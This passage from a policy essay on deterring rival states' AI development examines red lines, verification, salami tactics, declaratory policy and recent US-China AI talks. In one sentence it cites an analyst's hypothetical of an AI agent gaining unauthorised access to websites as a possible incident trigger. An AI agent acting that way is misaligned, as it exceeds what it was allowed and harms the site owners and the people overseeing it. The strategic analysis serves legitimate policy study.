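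The owner of the closed cluster could also run the same work on spare chips rented from the chatbot company. A red line that classifies projects by building would then permit that work.

### Ways of drawing the boundary

States could agree on a list of permitted work. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban large training runs, allows medium-sized ones if they use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research, even if nobody had foreseen it. This approach suits a treaty meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, but it suits MAIM much less well because honest companies in a competitive industry invent new methods all the time. A list of permitted uses would interfere less with business, but it would have to include software development, which is the best cover for automated AI research.

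Declaring sites is simpler. The draft treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A large undeclared cluster would then be suspicious in itself. Two rivals could get part of this benefit without a treaty by exchanging lists of their biggest sites, but the lists wouldn't show what each site is doing.

At declared sites, the treaty's inspectors would first check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need authorisation to switch between the two. Either method could distinguish the chatbot from a training laboratory but not from the closed cluster, because automated researchers also work by running existing models. According to the draft's accompanying text, once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to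 control the running of models, which would be more invasive.

A limit on the share of a company's compute used for AI research would address that activity more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues include a related measure, the fraction of compute used to upgrade safeguards, among their suggested metrics for an intelligence recursion. But a 20 percent limit would allow a company with 100,000 chips to use 20,000 for research, and 200,000 once it had a million. OpenAI would also have exceeded the limit in 2024, when experiments took most of its compute, even though people still did the research. A sudden rise in the share is a better reason to ask questions than to resort to sabotage.

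Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1992 Open Skies Treaty as an example of mutual observation. The treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, and it limited camera resolution so that analysts could tell a tank from a truck without seeing every detail. Aerial photographs can't distinguish AI projects in the same way, because a chatbot and a fleet of AI researchers can run in the same building. Flights could confirm a list of declared sites, but governments would need records of chip use to classify the work inside.

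Those records would contain secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a speculative option, that an AI system inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility complies. Unlike a human inspector, who might remember or leak what he saw, an AI verifier could in principle reveal nothing beyond its verdict, but both governments would have to trust the system and agree on the definition it applied. A bare verdict of "non-compliant" would also give the accused state nothing to rebut and other governments little reason to believe the accusation.

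Daley warns that even narrow reports can reveal more than the parties intend. A series of reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use. He wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what the systems collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he doesn't think this shows that a whole inspection regime could withstand a hostile government.

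Daley describes a similar problem in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered only three. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

### The enrichment limits in the 2015 Iran agreement

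The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful comparison because it let a state suspected of seeking nuclear weapons keep the technology that worried its rivals. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235, enough for power-reactor fuel but far below weapons grade. It could keep only 300 kilograms of the enriched material, measured as uranium hexafluoride, and run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its main plant. American officials wanted a breakout time of about a year, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits.

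They could estimate this because enrichment takes a calculable amount of work:

breakout time ≈ enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly work per centrifuge)

The permitted centrifuges could do about 4,000 standard units of enrichment work a year. If Iran used its permitted stockpile and then natural uranium, one bomb would take nearly 4,000 units, or about a year. With enough 3.67 percent uranium for the whole bomb, Iran would have needed only about 1,300 units, or four months. This is why the agreement limited the stockpile as well as the level of enrichment.

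Inspectors could measure the enrichment level, weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges. They could also detect particles left by secret enrichment. Computation leaves no comparable residue, and no instrument can measure how close a computing job is to automated AI research. Compute thresholds set a numerical limit, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute can produce more capable AI, whereas the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium stays the same.

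Conversion is also much faster with AI. The owner of a chatbot cluster could turn it over to AI researchers by loading different software, perhaps within days. Most of the warning time would then depend on how long the research took, which nobody can calculate the way they can calculate enrichment time for centrifuges. The text accompanying MIRI's draft treaty warns that existing chips may make breakout too quick. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but the draft keeps them so that people can keep using today's AI.

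The Iran nuclear agreement set measurable limits, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. A government considering similar limits on its AI projects would have reason to ask how long its rival would keep its side of the deal.

### Inspections won by threats

Much of the evidence for classifying projects would have to come from inspections. Abecassis thinks a state can't obtain these through threats, because the threats already depend on detecting violations. He adds that any transparency obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny.

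Hendrycks and Khoja's essay contains an indirect reply to the circularity objection. They write that deterrence can begin with the espionage and sabotage that states can already carry out alone, and "mature into a system of international verification". They think states won't rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage is one.

The reply works if spies can find enough evidence to support the first threats. That is plausible for an enormous project with many employees, but much less plausible for a few thousand AI systems doing research on a chatbot company's spare chips.

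Fear of a mistaken attack could also lead states to accept inspections. In the earlier calculation, a harmless project faced a 50 percent chance of sabotage when the threatening state classified projects badly. If inspections cut that to 10 percent, they would be worth 4 to the project's owner (0.4 × 10), which might be more than many companies' secrets are worth. This incentive would exist even if the threatening state couldn't detect violations reliably. But until inspections began, the threat in that example would be too indiscriminate to deter the rival. It would also have to frighten the owners of harmless projects, which is close to the blackmail that Abecassis expects states to resist.

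This incentive would be weakest for the states and sites that most need inspecting. Daley points out that a country expecting its lead to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to warn its rivals. The owner of the military planning system might also refuse inspectors for ordinary reasons, so a refusal would not show whether the site's work was destabilizing.

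## Salami tactics and gradual crossing

A rival's tolerated AI project can become destabilizing through changes that are each too small to justify sabotage, so a government could classify all of the rival's projects correctly and still never find a good moment to respond. Strategists call the deliberate use of such steps salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

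### How small steps wear down a commitment

Schelling was sure that a child invented salami tactics. A boy who is told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before, and then he starts to wade. Soon he is swimming, and his parents are asking him not to go too far out.

Salami tactics work because few commitments are exact. However firmly a government guards a border, it won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. The threat doesn't apply below some threshold, and a challenger can look for that threshold by probing. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call this a mistake if the other side objects. If the other side doesn't, the challenger tries something bigger and treats the earlier act as a precedent. When violations grow gradually, the latest one may never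 look worth fighting over.

*Credible Commitments* describes a scenario in which the Soviet bloc takes West Berlin through a series of steps, each with an explanation and none plainly an invasion. After some border clashes, a Soviet division arrives, supposedly to keep things calm. The corridor to the city then closes, which the East Germans call an exercise of sovereignty, and they offer to supply the starving city themselves.

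Salami tactics can also fail when a challenger doesn't know where the threshold for a response is and crosses it by accident. Schelling thought the Soviets had used these tactics in Cuba for a long time before they pushed too far. He also thought the Korean War may have begun as an attack that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold.

### The gaps that challengers use

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for ways around them. The challenger's main tool is the fait accompli, a limited gain taken without permission in the hope that the other side will relent rather than escalate. Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) compares a fait accompli to grabbing someone's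 wallet and betting that the owner won't attack to get it back, rather than shooting the owner or threatening him until he hands it over.

Altman collected data on land grabs since 1918 and found that states gained territory by seizing it far more often than by threatening a neighbour until it gave the land up. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Only one of 36 island seizures, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to war.

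States choose targets they expect to get away with seizing, so these figures don't mean that a state could seize any island at a risk of one in 36. Long series of grabs are also rare, and only about seven sets of territorial gains since 1918 resemble salami slicing, including Germany's in the 1930s. AI progress, by contrast, comes as a long series of small steps whether or not anyone plans it that way.

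In Altman's theory, a red line is especially vulnerable if it has any of four weaknesses, and all four occur with AI:

- It is arbitrary if nothing important changes at the line. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is hardly different from one trained with 0.9 × 10^26.
- It is imprecise if nobody can say exactly where it runs, as with "fully automated" research.
- It is incomplete if it leaves another route open. A limit on training runs doesn't stop a state from stealing a finished model.
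- It is unverifiable if the threatening state can't tell whether the rival has crossed it, as with AI research hidden in a commercial data centre.

Fixing one weakness in a red line can leave others. A compute threshold, for instance, is precise but arbitrary and incomplete. Altman therefore warns that a clear public policy is "no panacea" against faits accomplis.

### A model with ten steps

Suppose the threatening state would lose 100 from a rival's full advance and 20 from responding. The rival advances in ten steps, each of which causes a loss of 10. Responding to any one step means losing 20 to prevent a loss of 10, so a government that judges each step by itself never responds and ends up losing 100.

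The result changes if the government counts something more than the latest step.

- Cumulative change: if a response would undo everything the rival has gained, it is worthwhile after three steps, when it saves 30. A rival that knows this will stop after two steps and keep them. If the response cost 60, the rival could safely take six.
- Expected next steps: if a response would block the present step and all later ones, answering the first step could save the full 100. Suppose instead that each step leads to another with probability q. Answering the first then saves 10 × (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹), which is more than 20 once q is just above one half.
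- Reputation: suppose the government has five other disputes with 10 at stake in each, and a firm response here would cut its chance of losing each one by 25 percentage points. That is worth another 12.5 (5 × 10 × 0.25), so answering the first step saves 22.5 in all.

Each calculation assumes that one response ends the advance. If sabotage stopped only one step and the rival tried again each time, the deterring state would lose 200 over ten responses to avoid losing 100. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, reports that in two tabletop exercises about AI, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

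Waiting is also more dangerous if each step makes the rival harder to attack. A better AI model might do this by helping to defend the rival's networks. Suppose each step causes a government a loss of 10, and responding would cause it a loss of 20 at the first step and 10 more at each later one. By the tenth step, the accumulated loss is 100, but responding would cause a loss of 110. The government would never act if it waited for the accumulated loss to exceed the loss from responding.

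### Smooth progress and deliberate evasion

Abecassis expects the speed-up that AI researchers get from leading models to grow smoothly, which would make it hard at any point to justify saying that a rival had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Even the rapid rise in AI-led research that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged only about four percentage points a month.

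Steps of the same size can have very different effects, since automating the last human tasks speeds up research far more than automating the first. In the model, this is like eight steps that each cause a loss of 2, followed by two that each cause a loss of 42. The accumulated loss after eight steps is only 16, so a government that counted past losses would respond at the ninth, with one step left. To respond earlier, it would have to act on the losses it expected while the visible harm was still small.

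Hendrycks and Khoja propose refining an ambiguous red line through talks. This would help if it made the line clearer, but if each round accepted whatever the rival had done since the last one, the talks would make salami tactics easier.

Most AI progress isn't salami tactics in Schelling's sense. A company that releases a slightly better model every few months is competing for customers, and would do so even if no foreign government had drawn a red line. Deliberate evasion would look more like a developer whose staff had stopped reading the results of experiments but still signed off on every one, purely to stay on the permitted side of the line.

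A government probing a red line and a company pushing ahead to beat its commercial competitors could leave a rival equally exposed, but they call for different responses. The government is watching for a reaction, so a sharp warning may stop it. The company may not be paying attention to Beijing at all. It might even cross a line on capabilities by accident, since, as Abecassis notes, developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws.

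It is difficult to tell whether a rival is evading a limit or obeying it, because either could mean staying slightly below it. If a rival's data centres all had slightly fewer chips than the limit, they would clearly have been designed with the limit in mind, but that could be a way of complying. Analysts still disagree about whether Iran was evading or obeying the red line that Israel drew in 2012.

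### Israel's red line on enriched uranium

In September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not accumulate enough 20 percent enriched uranium to make its first nuclear bomb after further enrichment. Analysts estimated the necessary stock at roughly 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. Bringing uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material.

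According to a commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, it was unclear whether "90 percent" in the drawing meant progress towards a bomb or a level of enrichment.

Israel had also moved its earlier lines. According to Graham Allison's *Red Lines in the Sand* (Foreign Policy, 2012), Israeli officials objected to an Iranian nuclear power plant, then to the technical ability to run an enrichment plant, then to enrichment itself, and in 2006 to enrichment beyond a limited number of cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). Each time Iran crossed a line, Israel declared that the real line was the next stage. Allison compared this to the boy who cried wolf, and expected Iran to reach Netanyahu's new line in about six months.

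Iran didn't reach the red line. It kept producing uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, but converted much of it into oxide, a form suitable for reactor fuel. By November 2013 it had made about 410 kilograms of the gas and still held about 196. That month it agreed to stop producing the gas and to dilute or convert what was left.

Iran kept below Netanyahu's line for over a year while still enriching. It converted much of its 20 percent enriched gas, as a government that took his threat seriously would, but it had started doing so before his speech, and sanctions gave it another reason for restraint. Meanwhile, it installed thousands more centrifuges, some of a faster type, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb from less enriched uranium. The line may have limited Iran's stock of 20 percent enriched uranium without slowing the programme much. Iran resumed 20 percent enrichment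 in 2021 and passed the 2012 limit within about a year and a half, but Israel didn't openly attack its enrichment plants until June 2025.

Analysts also disagreed about whether this was the right line. Another Washington Institute analysis proposed several red lines, to block secret routes to a weapon as well as an open dash for one. Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias, in an article that the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, preferred President Obama's line against an actual weapon. They thought Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal without a nuclear test, which would be hard to miss. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on setting a red line, and that governments prefer to look at tangible indicators rather than work out what the other side wants, which is harder.

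Iran stayed within a limit on one material while adding centrifuges, and an AI developer could likewise stay within a compute limit while improving its algorithms.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The party that draws a red line can also move it, even if no adversary has crossed it. Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

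Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because a model could clearly be near a threshold while it remained unclear whether the model had passed it. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

These are serious arguments, and the point about thresholds fits what one would expect from gradual progress. They also suited the company commercially. The pledge barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, because the dangerous models it covered were still some way off. By 2026 a pause could have made the company lose its position in the industry, and the revised policy keeps the option mainly for cases where pausing would do the company the least harm.

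A state that threatens sabotage would face similar pressure. It can easily draw a red line years in advance, but war becomes a real prospect only when a rival reaches the line. By then, there will be respectable reasons to conclude that the line was in the wrong place. A foreign government would also be unwise to rely on a company's own policy, since the company can rewrite it.

### Remedies and what they cost

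Altman and Powers warn in *When Redlines Fail* (2022) that an adversary can ignore a public red line, but they don't think governments should abandon red lines. Several changes could make a red line harder to cross gradually.

A government could choose a focal point, a limit that stands out to both sides without much explanation. A round number such as 10^26 FLOP stands out somewhat, but a qualitative difference stands out more. "No AI system may decide what goes into your next leading model" is easier to defend than "AI may make no more than 40 percent of those decisions", because going from none to some is more conspicuous than going from 40 to 41 percent. However, focal points fit the danger poorly. A rule of "none" would forbid trivial automated choices, and a round number would let the rival do anything short of it.

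Altman favours tripwires, such as the Western troops in West Berlin, whom the Soviets couldn't have overrun without starting a fight. Resident inspectors might serve as a tripwire for AI, since expelling them would be a single, visible act. But the rival would have to let them in, and could then restrict their access one room at a time. A visible act also doesn't guarantee a response. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006 without being attacked.

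Cumulative measures compare the rival's present position with a fixed baseline rather than with its position a month earlier. A government might respond once AI had taken over a stated share of research decisions since 2026, however gradually that happened. Both sides would need reliable records from the start, and the rival could still advance right up to the limit. A late response also might not undo the rival's gains, because researchers would remember a better algorithm even if an attacker destroyed their chips.

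If a state expects a rival to take three steps past any line before anyone responds, it can draw the line three steps early. Abecassis prefers limits on chips and data centres for this reason. But an early line bans much harmless work, and the threat behind it is harder to believe because an early step is less worth going to war over. Israel's early lines against Iran failed in roughly this way.

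Limits on the rate of change avoid the need to choose a final threshold. Two states might agree that neither would more than double its AI computing capacity in a year, which would give both more time to notice trouble. But a state that advances slowly can still reach dangerous capabilities eventually, and equal percentage limits favour the leader. If one side has 100 units of capacity and the other 20, two years of doubling give them 400 and 80, and the gap grows from 80 to 320. A limit on hardware also doesn't prevent faster progress in software.

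Graduated responses make it worthwhile to answer small steps. In the model, a state would benefit every time from a response that did it 5 units of harm and prevented a step that would do it 10. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water. In 1945, when French troops refused to leave part of northern Italy, President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army, and the troops left. Washington could similarly suspend chip sales to China after a minor violation, and Beijing could restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs.

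A quick response also helps, because a government has most reason to fear punishment just after it crosses a line. In August 2013, a chemical attack in Syria crossed an American red line. The threat of air strikes then helped persuade the Syrian government to surrender its declared chemical weapons, although it later used such weapons again.

A rival may accept a small penalty as the consequence of going ahead. If a step is worth 15 to the rival and the penalty sets it back 8, it will accept the penalty and continue. The threatening state then has to raise the penalty, and the rival may retaliate in kind, so that both move towards open conflict through steps that each seemed too small to cause it.

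## What governments could say about their red lines

How far a rival goes with its AI projects depends partly on what the state trying to deter it has told it. A government's declaratory policy is what it says, publicly or privately, about when and how it would respond. The example in the table below is a Chinese government worried about automated AI research in the United States.

| Form | What Beijing might say | What Washington learns | What Beijing is committed to |
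|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit public line | "We will respond if AI systems take over the research behind an American company's next leading model." | Which activity to avoid | Responding to a visible violation, or looking weak |
| Vague public warning | "We will not accept a bid for AI dominance." | That Beijing is worried, but not what would provoke it | Little, because Beijing can decide later what counts |
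| Private message | "This project alarms us, for these reasons." | Possibly a great deal, including details Beijing wouldn't publish | Less than after a public threat, because Beijing can drop the matter quietly |
| Jointly agreed definition | "We both define automated AI research as follows." | How Beijing reads the words, and what it would accept for its own companies | Applying the same definition to itself |
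| Silence | Nothing | Only what it can infer from Chinese behaviour | Nothing |

A precise public line shows the rival what to avoid, but it can also suggest that everything short of it is allowed. In a January 1950 speech, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and critics blamed the speech, although historians disagree about how much it mattered. A red line at full automation could look like permission to automate 95 percent of AI research, which in the earlier calculation made a company 20 times as fast. A government can add that it doesn't consent to anything short of the line, but this brings back some of the uncertainty that a precise line removes.

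A vague warning doesn't imply that a rival may do anything short of a specific line. But a rival that can't tell what is forbidden may guess wrong, or conclude that the government issuing the warning hasn't decided.

Private messages let a government be specific without humiliating the rival, which can then change course without admitting why. They can also supplement a vague public warning. In September 2022, after Russian hints about using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned publicly of "catastrophic consequences" and said that Washington had spelled out in private what that meant. With AI, the people who need to hear the message may work for a company rather than the government. If Beijing privately warned the State Department about a project at OpenAI and officials kept the warning secret, OpenAI might cross the line without knowing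 it existed.

A joint definition would prevent many arguments about wording, but it would take the longest to produce, and a rival could prolong the talks while its companies advanced. Washington and Beijing don't yet use the same name for the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Trump wrote that Xi Jinping seemed to like the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". A definition of automated research would be much harder to agree on than a name.

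Silence can't deter a rival from an activity if the rival doesn't suspect that anyone objects to it. Silence suits a government that expects to destroy a project rather than discourage one. Israel gave no public warning before it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and it didn't acknowledge the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

A government could also declare that it won't attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the US government make this commitment official doctrine. The essay acknowledges that there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem alone. It offers them as part of an alternative to MAIM, since a state that kept the promise would have no red line to enforce.

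### Audience costs

The main advantage of a public threat is that backing down from it is embarrassing. Political scientists call the resulting loss of domestic support an "audience cost." James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who would face high audience costs can make more believable threats, because a bluffing leader would hesitate to risk them.

Suppose a leader would suffer 20 units of harm from responding to a violation and 15 from ignoring it. The leader would ignore it, and a rival that knew this would go ahead. If a public threat added an audience cost of 8 for ignoring the violation, the harm from ignoring it would rise to 23, and the leader would respond.

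The same 8-point audience cost could also cause a mistake. Suppose a real violation would cost 40 if ignored, but only 32 percent of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example. The expected cost of waiting is then 12.8 (0.32 × 40), so the leader should wait. But if the public already believes that the rival has crossed the line, the audience cost raises the total to 20.8, and the leader responds to an alarm that is probably false.

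Audience costs depend on whether the public can see that a rival has crossed the line. Newspapers can print photographs of a large data centre, but voters may never learn that AI systems have taken over a laboratory's research. A leader who didn't want to respond could keep the evidence secret or call it inconclusive. A public threat is therefore least binding when a rival automates its research, which is the activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

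Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter. Leaders often word their threats loosely enough to leave themselves a way out, and voters may care more about whether a policy worked than whether it was consistent. China's leaders face no competitive elections, although party elites and nationalist citizens may still punish them for looking weak.

### Does a red line have to be clear?

Abecassis and other critics of MAIM argue that a rival can't obey a red line without knowing where it is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that if each side threatened war over ambiguous conditions, both would watch the other's AI work with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and could easily misread it.

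Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence means shaping a rival's perception of risk, and that precise lines are one way to do this, along with strategic ambiguity and continuing communication. They note that American generals have indicated the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that laws constrain people effectively with words that legislators leave undefined, such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids such words, is particularly fragile.

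A threat can work without a precise threshold, but an attack that blacks out a city is obvious to both the attacker and the victims. AI development is continuous and partly hidden, and the response has to come before the harm. That makes it more like preparing a cyberattack than carrying one out. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into critical infrastructure networks so that they could disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis, which China denied. If the agencies were right, the vague nuclear threat may have deterred an attack on the grid, but it didn't deter China from preparing for one.

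The word "reasonable" works in law largely because there are courts. A driver accused of carelessness can study earlier cases, hire a lawyer and appeal, and the penalty for a borderline mistake is usually bearable. No court could tell an American company whether its use of AI researchers was reasonable, and the company might first learn that a rival state considered it unreasonable when its data centre was sabotaged. Still, flexible standards are most useful when cases are rare and varied, as destabilizing AI projects may be, because writing a separate rule for each would be wasted effort. A standard could also cover a route to superintelligence that nobody had foreseen.

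Whether a vague line deters a rival depends heavily on the size of the punishment. Suppose a rival gains 10 from each of ten steps towards automated research and thinks the line is equally likely to be at any of them. Crossing the line would bring a punishment that sets the rival back 45 and ends its advance. The first step carries a one in ten chance of punishment, so the rival expects to lose 4.5 on average for a gain of 10. If nothing happens, the line must be at one of the nine remaining steps, so the next step is riskier. The rival is willing to take six steps but not the seventh, where the chance of punishment would be one in four and the average loss 11.25.

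That plan has a 60 percent chance of ending in a clash, because the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps and the rival takes six. If the rival knew the line was at the sixth step, it would stop after five. But if a response would set it back 120, even the first step would carry an expected loss of 12 for a gain of 10, and the rival would never start.

Vague warnings therefore suit nuclear retaliation much better than MAIM's early responses, which are meant to be mild enough to avoid a war. A clear line at the first step would deter a rival even with these milder responses, but only if the rival believed anyone would respond so early.

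If all other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival must recognise the sabotage and know what provoked it. Yet they also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can identify the saboteur. A developer whose training run failed mysteriously might learn that somebody objected to its work without knowing which activity to stop.

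### Taiwan and the 2018 nuclear posture

American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case of strategic ambiguity. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States would regard an attempt to decide Taiwan's future by force as of "grave concern", but the Act doesn't commit American forces to fight. President Biden said several times that they would, and his officials then said that the policy hadn't changed.

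Most of this ambiguity is about how the United States would respond. Beijing doesn't know whether Washington would fight, but both would recognise an invasion. A blockade would be less clear-cut. The policy is also meant to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence in the belief that American help is certain, a purpose that has no close parallel in AI.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was vaguer about the trigger. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. It didn't say how much damage would be "significant", and it openly kept some ambiguity about the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons.

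A rival can still stay safe by attacking none of those targets. A government could write an AI warning in the same style, naming the kinds of research that alarm it without giving a number. But to be equally safe, the rival would have to give up AI-assisted research altogether, which no leading company is likely to do. A government loses much less by leaving its response unclear than by leaving the trigger unclear, because a rival can obey a line without knowing the penalty for crossing it.

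### The American warning to Syria

In August 2012, President Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not make clear whether a small attack would count or what he would do about one.

In April 2013, the White House said that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. By mid-June the agencies had high confidence, and the White House promised military support to the Syrian opposition. On August 21, a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count.

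Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to authorise them. Before Congress had decided, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria agreed. By mid-2014, it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. It hadn't given up everything, and in 2017 it killed dozens of people in another sarin attack. President Trump then ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base.

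People still disagree about what the red line achieved. Critics, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta, thought Obama damaged American credibility by failing to strike. Obama said he was proud of the decision, and his defenders argue that air strikes couldn't have removed the stockpile. The warning failed to deter the August attack, but the threat of strikes that followed helped to compel a partial disarmament. Audience costs didn't work as the theory suggests, because polls showed most Americans opposed the strikes.

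The case is discouraging for red lines on AI because the trigger was comparatively easy to recognise. Unlike automated research, sarin leaves victims and chemical traces, yet the White House took about seven weeks to move from "varying degrees of confidence" to high confidence.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese statements about AI have dealt mostly with accidents, misuse and military decisions, rather than how far either country may develop the technology. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Xi and Trump agreed to start an AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, particularly wanted to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

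*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the Washington summit that month, he and Xi agreed to set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

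The White House didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

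Governments would respond to these incidents with a message rather than sabotage, and in most cases the harm would already have begun. But agreeing on them would be good practice for agreeing on a red line. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. A joint red line on automated research would require much the same arrangements, with more at stake.

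Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

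A rule about military decisions covers more than a rule about major actions. Choosing a route for a supply convoy, for example, is a military decision but hardly a major action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

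Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In early October he still opposed working with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, he spoke against "globalist regulation" of the technology. Beijing could learn from this that his position changes, but not what he would refuse to tolerate.

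None of these statements specifies a level or kind of AI development that would trigger a threatened response, and no government appears to have publicly declared such a red line. Either country may have given private warnings.

### A public posture backed by a classified framework

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose an American declaratory policy with the opposite purpose from MAIM, which is to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. A detailed and largely classified framework would guide officials' decisions, while a short and deliberately less specific public statement would influence adversaries. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, suggests consequences such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

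The policy would therefore threaten China for the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on and do nothing to stop China from building superintelligence. If Washington also adopted a red line against Chinese projects, it would call sabotage of its own AI a hostile act while reserving the right to sabotage China's. Washington could say that it would disable only projects that crossed a declared line, but Beijing could declare the same line and say the same.

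A red line on development could still be divided into public and classified parts. A government has good reasons to keep its intelligence sources and later responses secret, but the trigger has to be public because a rival can't obey a threshold that appears only in a classified document.

Gekker and colleagues warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic targets could draw attention to their value and vulnerability. They also point out that no American office is responsible for extending deterrence policy to threats against AI. Without one, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might each give Beijing a different idea of what the United States would punish.

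### Drafting a declaration
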